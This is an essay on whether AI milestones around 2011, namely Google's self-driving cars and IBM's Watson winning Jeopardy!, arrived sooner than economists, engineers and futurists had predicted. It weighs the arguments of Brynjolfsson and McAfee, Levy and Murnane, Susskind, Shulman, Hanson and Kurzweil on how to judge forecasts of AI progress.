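# Did AI milestones around 2011 arrive sooner than experts predicted? The debate, and how to judge surprise in AI progress

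## The two milestones and the claim made about them

In the early 2010s, economists, computer scientists and technology writers disagreed about whether artificial intelligence (AI) was advancing faster than experts had predicted. Two events became the standard examples. In October 2010, Google disclosed that it had cars driving themselves in ordinary traffic, and in February 2011, IBM's computer Watson beat two leading champions of the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

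Sebastian Thrun, the engineer in charge of the project, announced the cars on 9 October 2010 in a Google blog post, *What we're driving at* (2010). He wrote that they had covered more than 140,000 miles, including Lombard Street in San Francisco, the Pacific Coast Highway and a full circuit of Lake Tahoe. A trained safety driver always sat behind the wheel, a second operator watched the software from the passenger seat, and before each test somebody drove the route in an ordinary car to map it. Accounts usually add that the cars drove 1,000 miles with no human intervention, a figure that is not in Google's post. CBS News' *Robot Cars Invade Calif., on Orders From Google* credits it to the *New York Times*, and Carnegie Mellon (2010), a university with ties to about half the team, repeated it later that month. The figure presumably refers to unbroken runs of some length, since a fleet that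 needed only occasional help over 140,000 miles would have driven far more than 1,000 miles without intervention in total. In *Google robocar breakthrough*, Brad Templeton, a writer on robotic cars, took it to mean stretches of up to 1,000 miles.

Watson played two matches, which aired over three days. In *Jeopardy!* the clue takes the form of an answer, often containing a pun, and contestants race to buzz in with the matching question. Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more than $3 million on the show, as PBS's *Watson Wins* (2011) reported. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Watson had no internet connection, and it made some odd mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, according to IBM's own account, *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. Jennings, who had studied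 artificial intelligence, called the result "an impressive and unprecedented moment" in Paramount Press Express' *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' The IBM Challenge* (2011).

The disputed claim is that these milestones came sooner than experts had predicted. Its best-known statement is in *Race Against the Machine* (2011), a short book by the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleague Andrew McAfee. In the chapter that accompanies WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?*, a radio interview with Brynjolfsson, they compared Google's announcement with a 2004 book in which the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had used driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not easily take over. Watson was another example. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, they described recent progress as "so rapid and so surprising" that many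 organisations and policies were not keeping up. In the WBUR interview, Brynjolfsson said that "even technologists are caught off guard".

That last remark goes well beyond the comparison with the 2004 book. Two economists may have been wrong about driving while the people who built the cars were not surprised. Testing the claim requires establishing which experts it refers to, what they had said, and whether the event met their description.

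### Which experts

Levy and Murnane based their claim about driving on a theory of which tasks suit computers, which they had set out the year before with a fellow economist, David Autor. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argued that computers replace workers in tasks that a person can do by following explicit rules, and complement workers in less routine problem-solving and in complex communication. The reasoning was that a programmer has to tell the machine what to do. A program can work out the tax on a wage because anyone can write down the steps, but nobody can write down the steps for recognising a friend across the street, although nearly everyone can do it. Recognising a friend is an example of pattern recognition, in which people pick out what matters in a mass of sights and sounds without being able to state the rule they are using.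 Levy and Murnane put driving in traffic in this category, and they thought conversation was hard for computers too.

The theory implied that computers would be weak at both tasks. A self-driving car in traffic has to identify the objects around it and predict what they will do next, and a *Jeopardy!* clue can depend on wordplay. So Brynjolfsson and McAfee had some reason to treat the two events as more than isolated feats. If machines could go from following rules to recognizing patterns within a few years, the distinction between the two was a poor guide to which work they would do next. But the 2003 thesis was about how computers change the content of jobs. It yields a prediction for 2010 only if one also assumes that the limits on what computers can do would stay the same.

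Engineers had other evidence. In a 2007 race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, driverless vehicles covered more than 50 miles of urban-style roads that they shared with human drivers. Google then recruited from the teams that had taken part in DARPA's races. In *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets*, IEEE Spectrum's reporter greeted the announcement with delight, but had thought the technology achievable in the near term since watching a car park itself at Stanford a year earlier. Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil expected much faster progress, with a machine passing for a human in conversation by 2029. The same event can therefore come sooner than labour economists expected but later than Kurzweil did.

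### What they had said

In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, quotes the prediction in a review of early AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years after Simon's deadline. A dated forecast like this doesn't show how sure Simon was. A fuller forecast gives a probability for each date, or at least a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

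Chris Urmson, an engineer on Google's team, recalled a similar judgment from 2003, when the Pentagon had just announced a race in which driverless vehicles would have to cover more than 100 miles in 10 hours. The consensus among roboticists, he told Carnegie Mellon, was "too hard". Two years later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert. Progress may have outpaced the experts' expectations, but Urmson was speaking in 2010, when he knew the outcome, and "too hard" is not an estimate of how long the task would take. It would have been correct as a forecast for the first race, in 2004, when the best vehicle gave out in less than eight miles, but wrong as a forecast for 2005.

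A dated forecast is hard to judge if the event is vague. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can mark right or wrong without deciding how accurate a reliable forecast must be. He contrasts such forecasts with ones that can be checked by measurement, such as a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Thrun's expectation for the cars falls between these two kinds. Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) reports that he thought deployment was more than eight years away. That rules out the years before late 2018, but "deployment" could mean a few taxis in one suburb or cars on sale everywhere.

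### Whether the event met the description

Google's cars would have disproved a 2004 prediction that no computer would steer through city traffic by 2010, but not a prediction that no computer would replace truck drivers by then, because each car carried two people whose job was to watch it. The IEEE Spectrum reporter guessed that the cars could manage 99% of the time, and thought the tricky part was the last 1%, the moments that cause accidents whoever is driving. During one demonstration a human took over when a cyclist ran a red light, and again when a car in front stopped and began backing into a parking space. Whether Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right that the challenge of driving on populated roads had "largely been met" depends a good deal on what "largely" means.

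It is easy to verify that the computer Watson beat the best human players at *Jeopardy!*, on television, by a wide margin. People disagreed about what else it had achieved. Kurzweil saw a machine invading a supposedly unique human attribute, the ability to deal with the subtlety of language. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel enjoyed the show but thought Kurzweil's claim was too strong. A few days after the final, he wrote that Watson matched the text of a question against large masses of possible answer text and was "far from a human-level AI". He added that such a design barely scratches the surface of human intelligence (Goertzel 2011, *Watson*).

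Goertzel's objection depends on the difference between narrow and human-level AI. A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves pointed out that IBM's machines could not apply what they had learned about chess to *Jeopardy!*; people had to redesign and reprogram them and feed them different data. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasts, defines human-level AI as AI that can reproduce, approximately, everything a human can do. Another Open Philanthropy review, from 2016, suggests a much stricter test. The machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, after at most six months of training for each, and at no more than 10,000 times what the human costs. A forecaster could sensibly give different dates for the looser and the stricter definition.

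In each case, it is an open question how much can be inferred from a narrow success about the distance to human-level AI. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, told National Geographic (*Watson Wins Jeopardy!*, 2011) that Watson might turn out to be a major advance because, unlike most earlier AI projects, it did not depend mainly on a single technique.

The date of a milestone also depends on when somebody decides to build the machine, not only on when the technology makes it possible. The day after the final, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether anyone could have built something like Watson in 2000 and, if not, which developments of the decade had made the difference (Aaronson 2011). IBM's David Ferrucci had proposed the project to his bosses in 2006. If a team could have done the same work years earlier, an expert who got the date of the victory wrong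 may have misjudged only IBM's choice of project, and not the state of the technology.

### Why people cared

For economists, the practical question was which jobs were safe. Bautz (2004) began *The New Division of Labor*, an interview with Levy and Murnane, by asking what kind of jobs people would have once the economy was back at full employment. The line between rules and patterns gave schools and young workers a usable answer, which was to avoid work that someone could write down as a procedure. If computers were now crossing that line, the advice would go out of date, perhaps within a single career. Brynjolfsson and McAfee no longer counted on pattern recognition or communication to protect anyone for long, but they still thought gardeners and restaurant busboys were safe for the time being. Robots had poor motor skills and tended to fall down stairs. IBM hoped to sell Watson's question-answering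 technology to hospitals and call centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale; Ken Jennings welcomes ‘our new computer overlords’* (2011). Jennings joked that quiz show contestant might be the first job Watson made redundant, but would not be the last.

People who worried about advanced AI wanted to know whether to expect it sooner. In January 2013, Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worked on the risks from such systems, discussed the timing in the comments under ahartell's *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Shulman put his median date for loosely human-level AI near the end of the century, provided no catastrophe stopped progress first. Yudkowsky was astonished. He replied that if he believed that, he would breathe a huge sigh of relief, put almost all his current time and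 funding into launching an organisation called CFAR, and write far more about biological catastrophes and global warming. Because a difference of a few decades would change his work this much, anyone in his position had reason to ask whether Watson and the Google cars were signs that the shorter estimates were right.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee hold that computers exceeded well-informed people's expectations. Shulman held that progress was decent but ordinary, with big innovations coming not much faster than before and results falling short of Kurzweil's predictions. Both views can be true, since Brynjolfsson and McAfee were comparing progress with the expectations of cautious economists and Shulman with those of an unusually bold futurist. Luke Muehlhauser, writing about long-range forecasts in general, found that forecasters had so often left out precise wording and probabilities that we can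 learn little from their old predictions about how well anyone can forecast ten years ahead. That would make it hard to say how surprised the experts of 2011 should have been.

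## The view that machines overtook expert expectations

After the recession of 2007 to 2009, American companies soon resumed buying equipment and software, but not hiring. Some economists blamed a slowdown in innovation. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012), in *Race Against The Machine*, a summary of their book, argued instead that the pace of innovation had "sped up so much" that it left many people behind. As evidence of this acceleration, they argued that technology had surprised people who had studied the matter carefully.

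Levy and Murnane's 2004 book put information-processing tasks on a spectrum, with arithmetic at the easy end and driving in traffic at the hard end. Their other example of a very hard task for machines was complex communication, meaning conversation that is complicated, emotional or ambiguous. The first DARPA race, held the same year, seemed to support their view of driving. Google then announced its self-driving cars in October 2010. In January 2011 the translation company Lionbridge announced the first customers for GeoFluent, a system developed with IBM to translate online chats between customers and support staff. One company tried it on chats with Chinese and Spanish customers, and about 90% of the people asked found the translations clear enough to act on. In February, Watson won at a game that Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought required both abilities at once. In the chapter that WBUR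 reprinted, they wrote that driving had gone in "just six years" from an example of what computers couldn't do to an example of what they had done.

The comparison is persuasive because the 2004 book was a good one, whereas a careless pundit's error would have shown nothing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also thought Google's engineers had tackled the difficulty directly rather than finding a way around it. The cars combined video, radar and laser sensors with the data Google had gathered for its maps. GeoFluent is weaker evidence because it handled exchanges between large companies and their customers, for which Lionbridge had libraries of past translations. Those exchanges are very different from emotional or ambiguous conversation.

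### What Levy and Murnane wrote about driving

The passage is short. A truck driver takes in a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. A programmer could begin with a video camera and other sensors, Levy and Murnane wrote, but a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to weigh so much at once that they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" the driver follows. Putting such knowledge into software "for all but highly structured situations" was, they thought, "at present" enormously difficult. They concluded that computers "cannot easily substitute for humans" in this kind of work. (Where Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote that sentence, it ends with "jobs like truck driving" in square brackets, which are their words.)

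The original includes "at present", "easily" and an exception for structured situations, but these hedges dropped out as other people retold it. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that the book "asserts that it is not automatable", directly above a quotation that includes "at present". *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that about 47% of American jobs were at risk from computers, kept only the sentence about the left turn and summarised it as a claim that driving is "insusceptible to automation". It also argued that truck driving "will soon be automated", though "soon" is no easier to score than "at present". In Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* (2014), the conclusion had become that driving would remain a human task "for the foreseeable future". The hedges were already missing in 2005, when MIT News, paraphrasing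 a question of Levy's, described non-routine work simply as the kind that computers cannot do. If Levy left them out himself, the later omissions are easier to excuse.

Autor and colleagues had hedged in the same way in 2003. They wrote that driving through city traffic takes visual and motor processing that "cannot at present" be put into programmable rules, and that tasks demanding flexibility or creativity "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computers. Their table of predictions includes truck driving, legal writing and medical diagnosis among the non-routine tasks. It describes how demand for each kind of work should change as computers get cheaper, but gives no dates. For truck driving, it lists "limited opportunities" for computers to replace or help the worker. They tested their model on past American data, from 1960 to 1998.

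Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, a paper adapted from the book, explained why they thought the left turn was so hard. What a driver sees, hears and feels through the brake pedal is difficult to represent in a form a computer can analyse. Even if that were solved, they thought it unlikely that anyone could work out the rules the driver uses to process this information. They drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that we know more than we can tell, and compared the problem to explaining to a child how to ride a bicycle. They placed the left turn among tasks that nobody could put into rules, "at least today".

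*The New Division of Labor* made a forecast about work, but hardly one about driving. The driving passage is in the chapter called "Why People Still Matter". In the first chapter, Levy and Murnane wrote that the boundary between human and computer advantage "shifts as computer scientists expand what computers can do". They expected it to keep shifting in the same direction, so that well-paid work would consist increasingly of expert thinking and complex communication, and they thought this pattern would probably last for some time. The last chapter is called "The Next Ten Years", which suggests a horizon of about 2014. A self-driving truck in 2010 would not have contradicted that forecast, because truck driving was never one of the good jobs that they expected computers to make more valuable. Watson comes closer to contradicting it, but answering quiz questions is still quite different from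 teaching a class or persuading a customer.

Still, someone who finds it hard to imagine how engineers could solve a problem presumably doesn't expect them to demonstrate a solution within six years. If asked in 2004 for the probability that cars would be driving themselves around San Francisco by 2010, Levy and Murnane would probably have given a low number. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's reading is a reasonable guess at what the two economists believed, but it is only a guess, because Levy and Murnane gave no probability at the time. Their 2013 reply can't supply one, since by then they knew what had happened.

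### The second half of the chessboard

Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that the progress surprised people because computing grows exponentially and people misjudge exponential growth. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of transistors on a minimum-cost chip had been doubling every 12 months. This trend is now called Moore's law. Brynjolfsson and McAfee used a doubling time of 18 months, which they called the most widely accepted figure.

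They borrowed an illustration from Kurzweil to show why such growth surprises people. The inventor of chess asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. After 32 squares the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, which he can supply. The debt becomes unmanageable only in the second half of the board, where the total reaches 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 grains, a pile bigger than Mount Everest.

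Brynjolfsson and McAfee then calculated when business computing had reached the second half of the chessboard. They started from 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis added information technology as a category of investment. The first square needs no doubling, so it takes 32 doublings to reach square 33, where the second half begins. At 18 months each, 32 doublings take 48 years, which gives 2006. The Google car and Watson arrived a few years later, and they saw both as early examples of what the second half would bring.

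They admitted that the question has no precise answer and called theirs a reasonable estimate, but it is very sensitive to its inputs. Every month added to the doubling time delays the result by 32 months. With a doubling every 12 months the second half begins in 1990, and with one every 24 months it begins in 2022. The result also depends on the starting year. Kurzweil, in *Turing’s Prophecy*, put the first square at the Second World War. In a passage from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that Book Excerptise transcribes, he counted about 32 doublings since the first computers of the 1940s and concluded, before the century ended, that the first half of the board was over. Kurzweil (2006) gave a doubling time of one year for the price performance of information technology.

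| Starting year | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 (around the first computers) | 1977 | 1993 | 2009 |
| 1958 (Brynjolfsson and McAfee's choice) | 1990 | 2006 | 2022 |
| 1965 (Moore's article) | 1997 | 2013 | 2029 |

A slightly longer doubling time gives a date that fits the events even better than 2006. Kurzweil's 32 doublings between the 1940s and the late 1990s took roughly 20 months each, and at that rate 32 doublings from 1958 happen to end in 2011, the year of Watson's victory. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in their 2012 summary that computers were "thousands of times" more powerful than 30 years before. Taken literally, this means fewer than 14 doublings, or more than two years for each, and the second half of the chessboard would not begin until the mid-2020s. They were probably speaking loosely.

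A more serious problem is that nothing special happens to an exponential curve at the midpoint. Each square holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined, and this is as true of the fifth square as of the thirty-third. The story works because the emperor has a limited amount of rice, so he runs out at a definite square. The equivalent limit for driving would be the computing power it requires, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not estimate. Without that number, nobody in 2004 could have used the chessboard to show that the car should arrive in 2010 rather than in 1995 or 2025.

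It is also doubtful that hardware mattered most. At one doubling every 18 months, hardware performance would have doubled four times between 2004 and 2010, a 16-fold increase. The vehicles in DARPA's desert races went from covering less than eight miles to finishing a 132-mile course in about the time of one doubling. Brynjolfsson and McAfee recognised that software improves as well, citing the computer scientist Martin Grötschel's finding that computers solved a standard optimisation problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Processors accounted for a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings in 15 years, which matches the 18-month rule. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of 43,000, or roughly one doubling a year. One optimisation problem is weak evidence about driving, but if driving improved mainly because of algorithms and data, the regularity of Moore's law doesn't explain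 the timing.

The remaining argument is psychological. It holds that people expect growth to be linear and so predict that technology will arrive later than it does. This bias is plausible, but it can't explain all expert errors. Herbert Simon, a leading expert on computers, predicted a computer chess champion about thirty years too early.

### A mistaken picture of how machines work

The Oxford economist Daniel Susskind proposed an explanation that does not depend on growth rates. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018), he argued that economists kept underestimating machines because they assumed that a machine can do a task only if a person can first state the rules for doing it. This assumption fairly described the expert systems that AI researchers built between the 1950s and the 1980s, for which specialists explained how they worked and programmers turned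 the explanations into code. Newer systems find the rules themselves, in data or by practising.

His examples come from after 2011. Researchers at Stanford, including Sebastian Thrun, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, built a system that identifies cancerous skin blemishes from photographs as accurately as dermatologists do. It draws on 129,450 past cases, and no dermatologist had to explain their reasoning to build it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which experts had long considered an awful move, and won the game.

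Autor had by then revised his account, accepting that machines could do some non-routine tasks by inferring from examples the unspoken rules that people follow. Susskind objected that the rules a machine finds need not be the ones people follow. He proposed asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning whether some set of rules, human or not, would let a machine perform it. This test seems right in principle, but it is less useful for forecasting, because the set of routinisable tasks changes over time and Susskind gives no way to tell which tasks will join it next, or when.

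I would expect his diagnosis to fit the 2003 paper best, and there it does fit much of the wording.

But Autor and colleagues also said in a footnote that it was a fallacy to think a computer must reproduce everything a person does. Cash machines had replaced many of the functions of bank tellers without verifying signatures or making polite conversation. Another footnote mentioned neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, as a developing technology that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Levy and Murnane's 2005 paper fits the diagnosis less well. They counted rules estimated from past cases among the rules a computer could follow, and gave the example of mortgage software that predicted default from 14 items in an application. They knew that machines could learn, but thought this kind of learning couldn't handle driving either. So at least part of their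 mistake was underestimating how far a known method would go.

Susskind presents the driving case as one of several in which economists wrote a task off too soon.

| Task | When economists called it hard to automate | What Susskind sets against it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | 2003 | A type of driverless car two years later |
| Legal writing | 2003 | Document automation in most major legal practices by 2018 |
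| Medical diagnosis | 2003 | Various diagnostic systems, including the one for skin cancer |
| Taking orders and waiting at tables | 2013 | 100,000 ordering tablets that two restaurant chains announced later that year |
| Identifying a bird from a glimpse | 2015 | An app later that year |

In all five examples, the economists wrote that machines could not readily do the task at the time, without predicting when they would. In the restaurant and bird examples, they had misjudged the present. If two restaurant chains could announce 100,000 tablets within months, the technology must have been more or less ready when the economists wrote. Their mistake suggests that they weren't following the technology closely, but it is little evidence of how fast the technology was moving.

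The events don't always match the descriptions either. The 2003 paper was about city traffic, but the driverless vehicles of 2005 crossed a desert, and Susskind concedes in a footnote that those early cars had a low level of autonomy, a point for which he thanks Frank Levy. A tablet takes the order and the payment but does not carry the food. Susskind also collected cases in which machines had caught up, so his list excludes tasks that economists correctly called hard, which makes the economists' record look worse than it may have been.

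### Whether technologists were surprised

If Susskind is right, the economists were surprised because their idea of AI was outdated. The people building learning systems should not have made the same mistake, and the field could have been moving as fast as its own researchers expected.

The two groups were not so clearly separate, however. Autor and colleagues thanked two MIT computer scientists, Randy Davis and Pete Szolovits, for clarifying issues in artificial intelligence. They also quoted a 1999 keynote address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in which the computer scientist Patrick Winston said that language programs were still "derailed by idioms, metaphors, convoluted syntax". So the economists' low opinion of machines' language ability did not come only from ignorance of the field. Twelve years later Watson handled many clues of that sort, but Winston was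 describing the programs of 1999, and he gave no date by which he expected better ones.

Brynjolfsson said in August 2012 that "even technologists are caught off guard", but WBUR named none of them in its summary of the interview. In their chapter, he and McAfee contrast the Google car only with what two economists had expected.

The technology columnist John Naughton offers some support for this view. In *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, he wrote that ten years earlier he would confidently have listed safe driving in a crowded city among the things computers could not do, though he had wondered whether this only reflected his ignorance of robotics. Naughton also quotes a *New Yorker* article by Burkhard Bilger, which has better evidence because it comes from inside Google's project. The company's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, laid out ten hundred-mile routes around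 the Bay Area and beyond, and a run did not count if the driver touched the wheel or the brakes. The routes total 1,000 miles, which is probably where the figure in the press reports came from. Chris Urmson, the engineer who recalled that roboticists had thought DARPA's desert race "too hard", remembered reacting with "How can you possibly do that?"

The team finished all ten routes in a year and a half. Urmson was among the best-informed people in the world on this subject, so his doubts count for more than those of any economist or columnist. But he described them to a journalist after the team had succeeded, and people who have done something difficult tend to remember it as having looked impossible. Brin and Page presumably thought the routes were achievable, or they would have set easier ones. Urmson's remark is consistent with his having expected the work to take five years, in which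 case the cars arrived early by his own estimate, or two, in which case they arrived roughly on time.

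## The view that progress was ordinary or behind schedule

Carl Shulman saw no acceleration in the years that Brynjolfsson and McAfee had examined. On 22 January 2013, in the comments under ahartell's LessWrong post, he answered a reader who had cited Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Shulman pointed out that brain scans had stopped getting much sharper, and that computers had stopped getting much faster at carrying out one instruction after another. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made several predictions about AI based on hardware growth, and they had turned out false.

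Shulman told Yudkowsky in person that his median date for human-level AI was 2083, the average of his last several predictions. He said this estimate was neither stable nor solid, and that he would revise it a lot if people with strong records in forecasting tournaments studied the question and disagreed.

He noted that researchers had worked on AI for 60 years or more while computing became steadily cheaper, so the progress up to 2013 came from better hardware and better software together. He asked whether the field was "halfway there", supposing the pace could continue. If it was, human-level AI would arrive after another 60 years, in about 2073. His own date implies that the field had come about 46% of the way. But he doubted that the pace would continue, because the parts of a chip were approaching the size of atoms and could not shrink much further.

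Shulman had also looked at how fast software was improving in games, speech, vision and navigation. Big innovations did not seem to be coming much faster than before, and when he extended the trends, programs took decades to match people, even at many tasks that fall well short of human-level AI. This answers Brynjolfsson and McAfee more directly than arguments about expectations do, because it compares the rate of progress with earlier rates. His comment gives no figures for the trends, so readers can't check how steady they were.

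### What Yudkowsky would have had to believe

Yudkowsky replied by listing what he would consider more likely if he learned that human-level AI had arrived only in 2120, with no great catastrophe to delay it. Shulman answered most of his points.

| What Yudkowsky would think more likely | Shulman's answer |
|---|---|
| Moore's law had almost stopped within 10 to 20 years of 2013 | Chip parts were due to reach atomic size in about that time |
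| Academic AI research was stagnating | The supposed stagnation was mainly growth at a slower rate |
| Machine learning had reached a plateau, or its best methods had stayed secret or never generalised | Machine learning was "on a roll", but one should check how much it improved results on particular tasks |
| Enthusiasts for nanotechnology were far too optimistic, and nobody had cracked protein folding | The enthusiasts had been too optimistic so far |
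| The world economy had slowed, and patent disputes and bad universities were stifling innovation | Populations in rich countries were declining |
| Regulation had held back biotechnology for good | Even on a fast schedule, genetically enhanced researchers would make most of their contribution late in the century |
| Anders Sandberg was wrong about uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer | Sandberg's own simulation of the date centred on about 2075 |

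The last answer is strong because Yudkowsky cited Sandberg as a reason to expect an earlier date, but Sandberg's central estimate for uploading was only eight years before Shulman's for AI.

The list also makes Shulman's view look harder to hold than it was. Yudkowsky asked about 2120, 37 years after Shulman's median of 2083, and someone with that median can still think 2120 rather late. The items did not all have to be true together. When one reader asked why Yudkowsky had joined them with "and", another explained that Yudkowsky would come to think each of them more probable, just as a wet garage floor makes it more probable both that it rained and that somebody left the door open.

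Shulman asked Yudkowsky how much of the remaining distance to human-level AI the field had covered between 2002 and 2012, and how much in the decade before. Neither gave a figure, but Shulman had already pointed to someone who had tried to collect such estimates.

### Hanson's progress estimate

The economist Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he compared the field he saw at a 2012 conference on probability in AI with the field he remembered from 1991. The most impressive demonstration at the conference was a program that watched simple videos and described them in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. Hanson thought this was pretty good for such a hard problem, but far below what a person can do.

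He then asked himself how much of the distance from the abilities of 20 years ago to human-level ability his field had covered since, and whether progress had sped up. He guessed 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few colleagues who had been in the field as long roughly agreed. He concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

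His figures imply a wait of more than a century. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance every 20 years, covering all of it takes 20/*f* years, of which 20 have passed. For 5% that is 400 years with 380 to go, and for 10% it is 200 years with 180 to go. Over the next five years, Hanson asked researchers he met at conferences and other events the same questions. The final column below extends each answer at a constant pace, regardless of the researcher's view on acceleration.

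| Year | Researcher and field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Human level at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robin Hanson, probability | 5–10% | None | 2192–2392 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 2392 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | None | 2192 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, language | 20% | Not given | 2093 |
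| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| 2015 | David Kelley, big data | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 2395 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 2196 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 2396 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | After 5990 |

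Cardie's answer comes closest to Shulman's 2083, which would need about 22% progress in 20 years. Hanson deliberately asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier. A researcher looking back can always define a field around whatever happened to work, which would make progress look faster than it was.

The answers are not very consistent. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, reported 10%, while Boi Faltings and Kautz both said that programs for satisfying constraints, such as drawing up a timetable that follows a list of rules, had already reached human level or passed it 20 years before. The three presumably had different tasks in mind. Cardie and Kautz differed by a factor of two on language, which moves the implied date by a century.

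Readers raised other objections in the comments, mostly about the word "distance". One observed that the percentages make sense if intelligence consists of many small tricks, as Hanson believed, because researchers can find them at a fairly regular rate. If it rests on a few deep principles, as Yudkowsky believed, a field could be at 5% one year and nearly finished a few years later. I think this is the most serious objection, because no survey of past progress can tell the two cases apart.

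Others asked about fields that were moving faster than Hanson's. He replied that he had reported on the subfield he knew best, made no claims about the rest, and would like their experts to publish comparable estimates. One reader suggested that a single subfield is usually advancing much faster than the others, and that such bursts account for perhaps half of all progress. This led to the question of which subfields had done so, and when. Someone also named serious researchers who expected human-level AI much sooner. The reply was that they were at the early end of expert opinion, far from the median.

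### Kurzweil's schedule

Hanson's figure of 5 to 10% is compatible with Kurzweil's date of 2045. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes an essay in which Kurzweil wrote that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when the century began. A rate that doubles every ten years gives roughly that total. At that pace, a field that covered 5% of the distance to human level between 1992 and 2012 would get there around 2051, and one that covered 10% would get there around 2042. Whether the date is close to Kurzweil's or several centuries away therefore depends almost entirely on Hanson's second question, whether progress was accelerating. Under steady doubling, the field would have progressed twice as much from 2002 to 2012 as it did from 1992 to 2002. Experienced researchers would probably have noticed this, but those Hanson asked in 2012 had not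 noticed any acceleration.

Watson was on schedule by Kurzweil's own curve. He expected a machine to pass for a human in conversation by 2029, and a program that could cope with puns in 2011 was a plausible step towards that. But this is a weak test of the curve, because many other results in 2011, including a narrow loss for Watson, would also have looked like plausible steps. Kurzweil had published many predictions for particular years, and those are a better test.

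In *Assessing Kurzweil* (January 2013), Stuart Armstrong reported how nine volunteers had graded 172 statements about the year 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. On a five-point scale, they judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group was harsher, judging 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil had given himself 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another.

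Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at judging himself. But the comparison with chance is difficult because nobody knows what score a well-informed person would have got by guessing. One grader gave an example from the book's passage on driving. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The grader marked the first prediction false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil one success out of two even though the second prediction took no foresight.

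Kurzweil defended his prediction about self-driving cars. According to *Ray Kurzweil claims 2009 predictions mostly inarguably accurate*, he admitted that they were not yet common but said people had thought them "crazy and centuries away" when he wrote the book. Google's cars were late by Kurzweil's forecast for 2009, since they were still test vehicles in October 2010. They were centuries early by the expectations of the people he described, and probably early by Levy and Murnane's. These comparisons can all be correct, but none of them measures how fast the technology was moving. Although Kurzweil had predicted self-driving cars, a reader of Armstrong's post called Google's car an "unexpected leap into the future" and doubted that Kurzweil himself had seen it coming.

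Shulman similarly wrote that the people who expected human-level AI before the middle of the century came mainly from groups selected for enthusiasm about it, such as those who attended conferences on the subject, and that the view was less common among AI researchers in general. AI in 2013 would therefore look behind schedule compared with the enthusiasts' forecasts, but might look about on time compared with those of the wider field.

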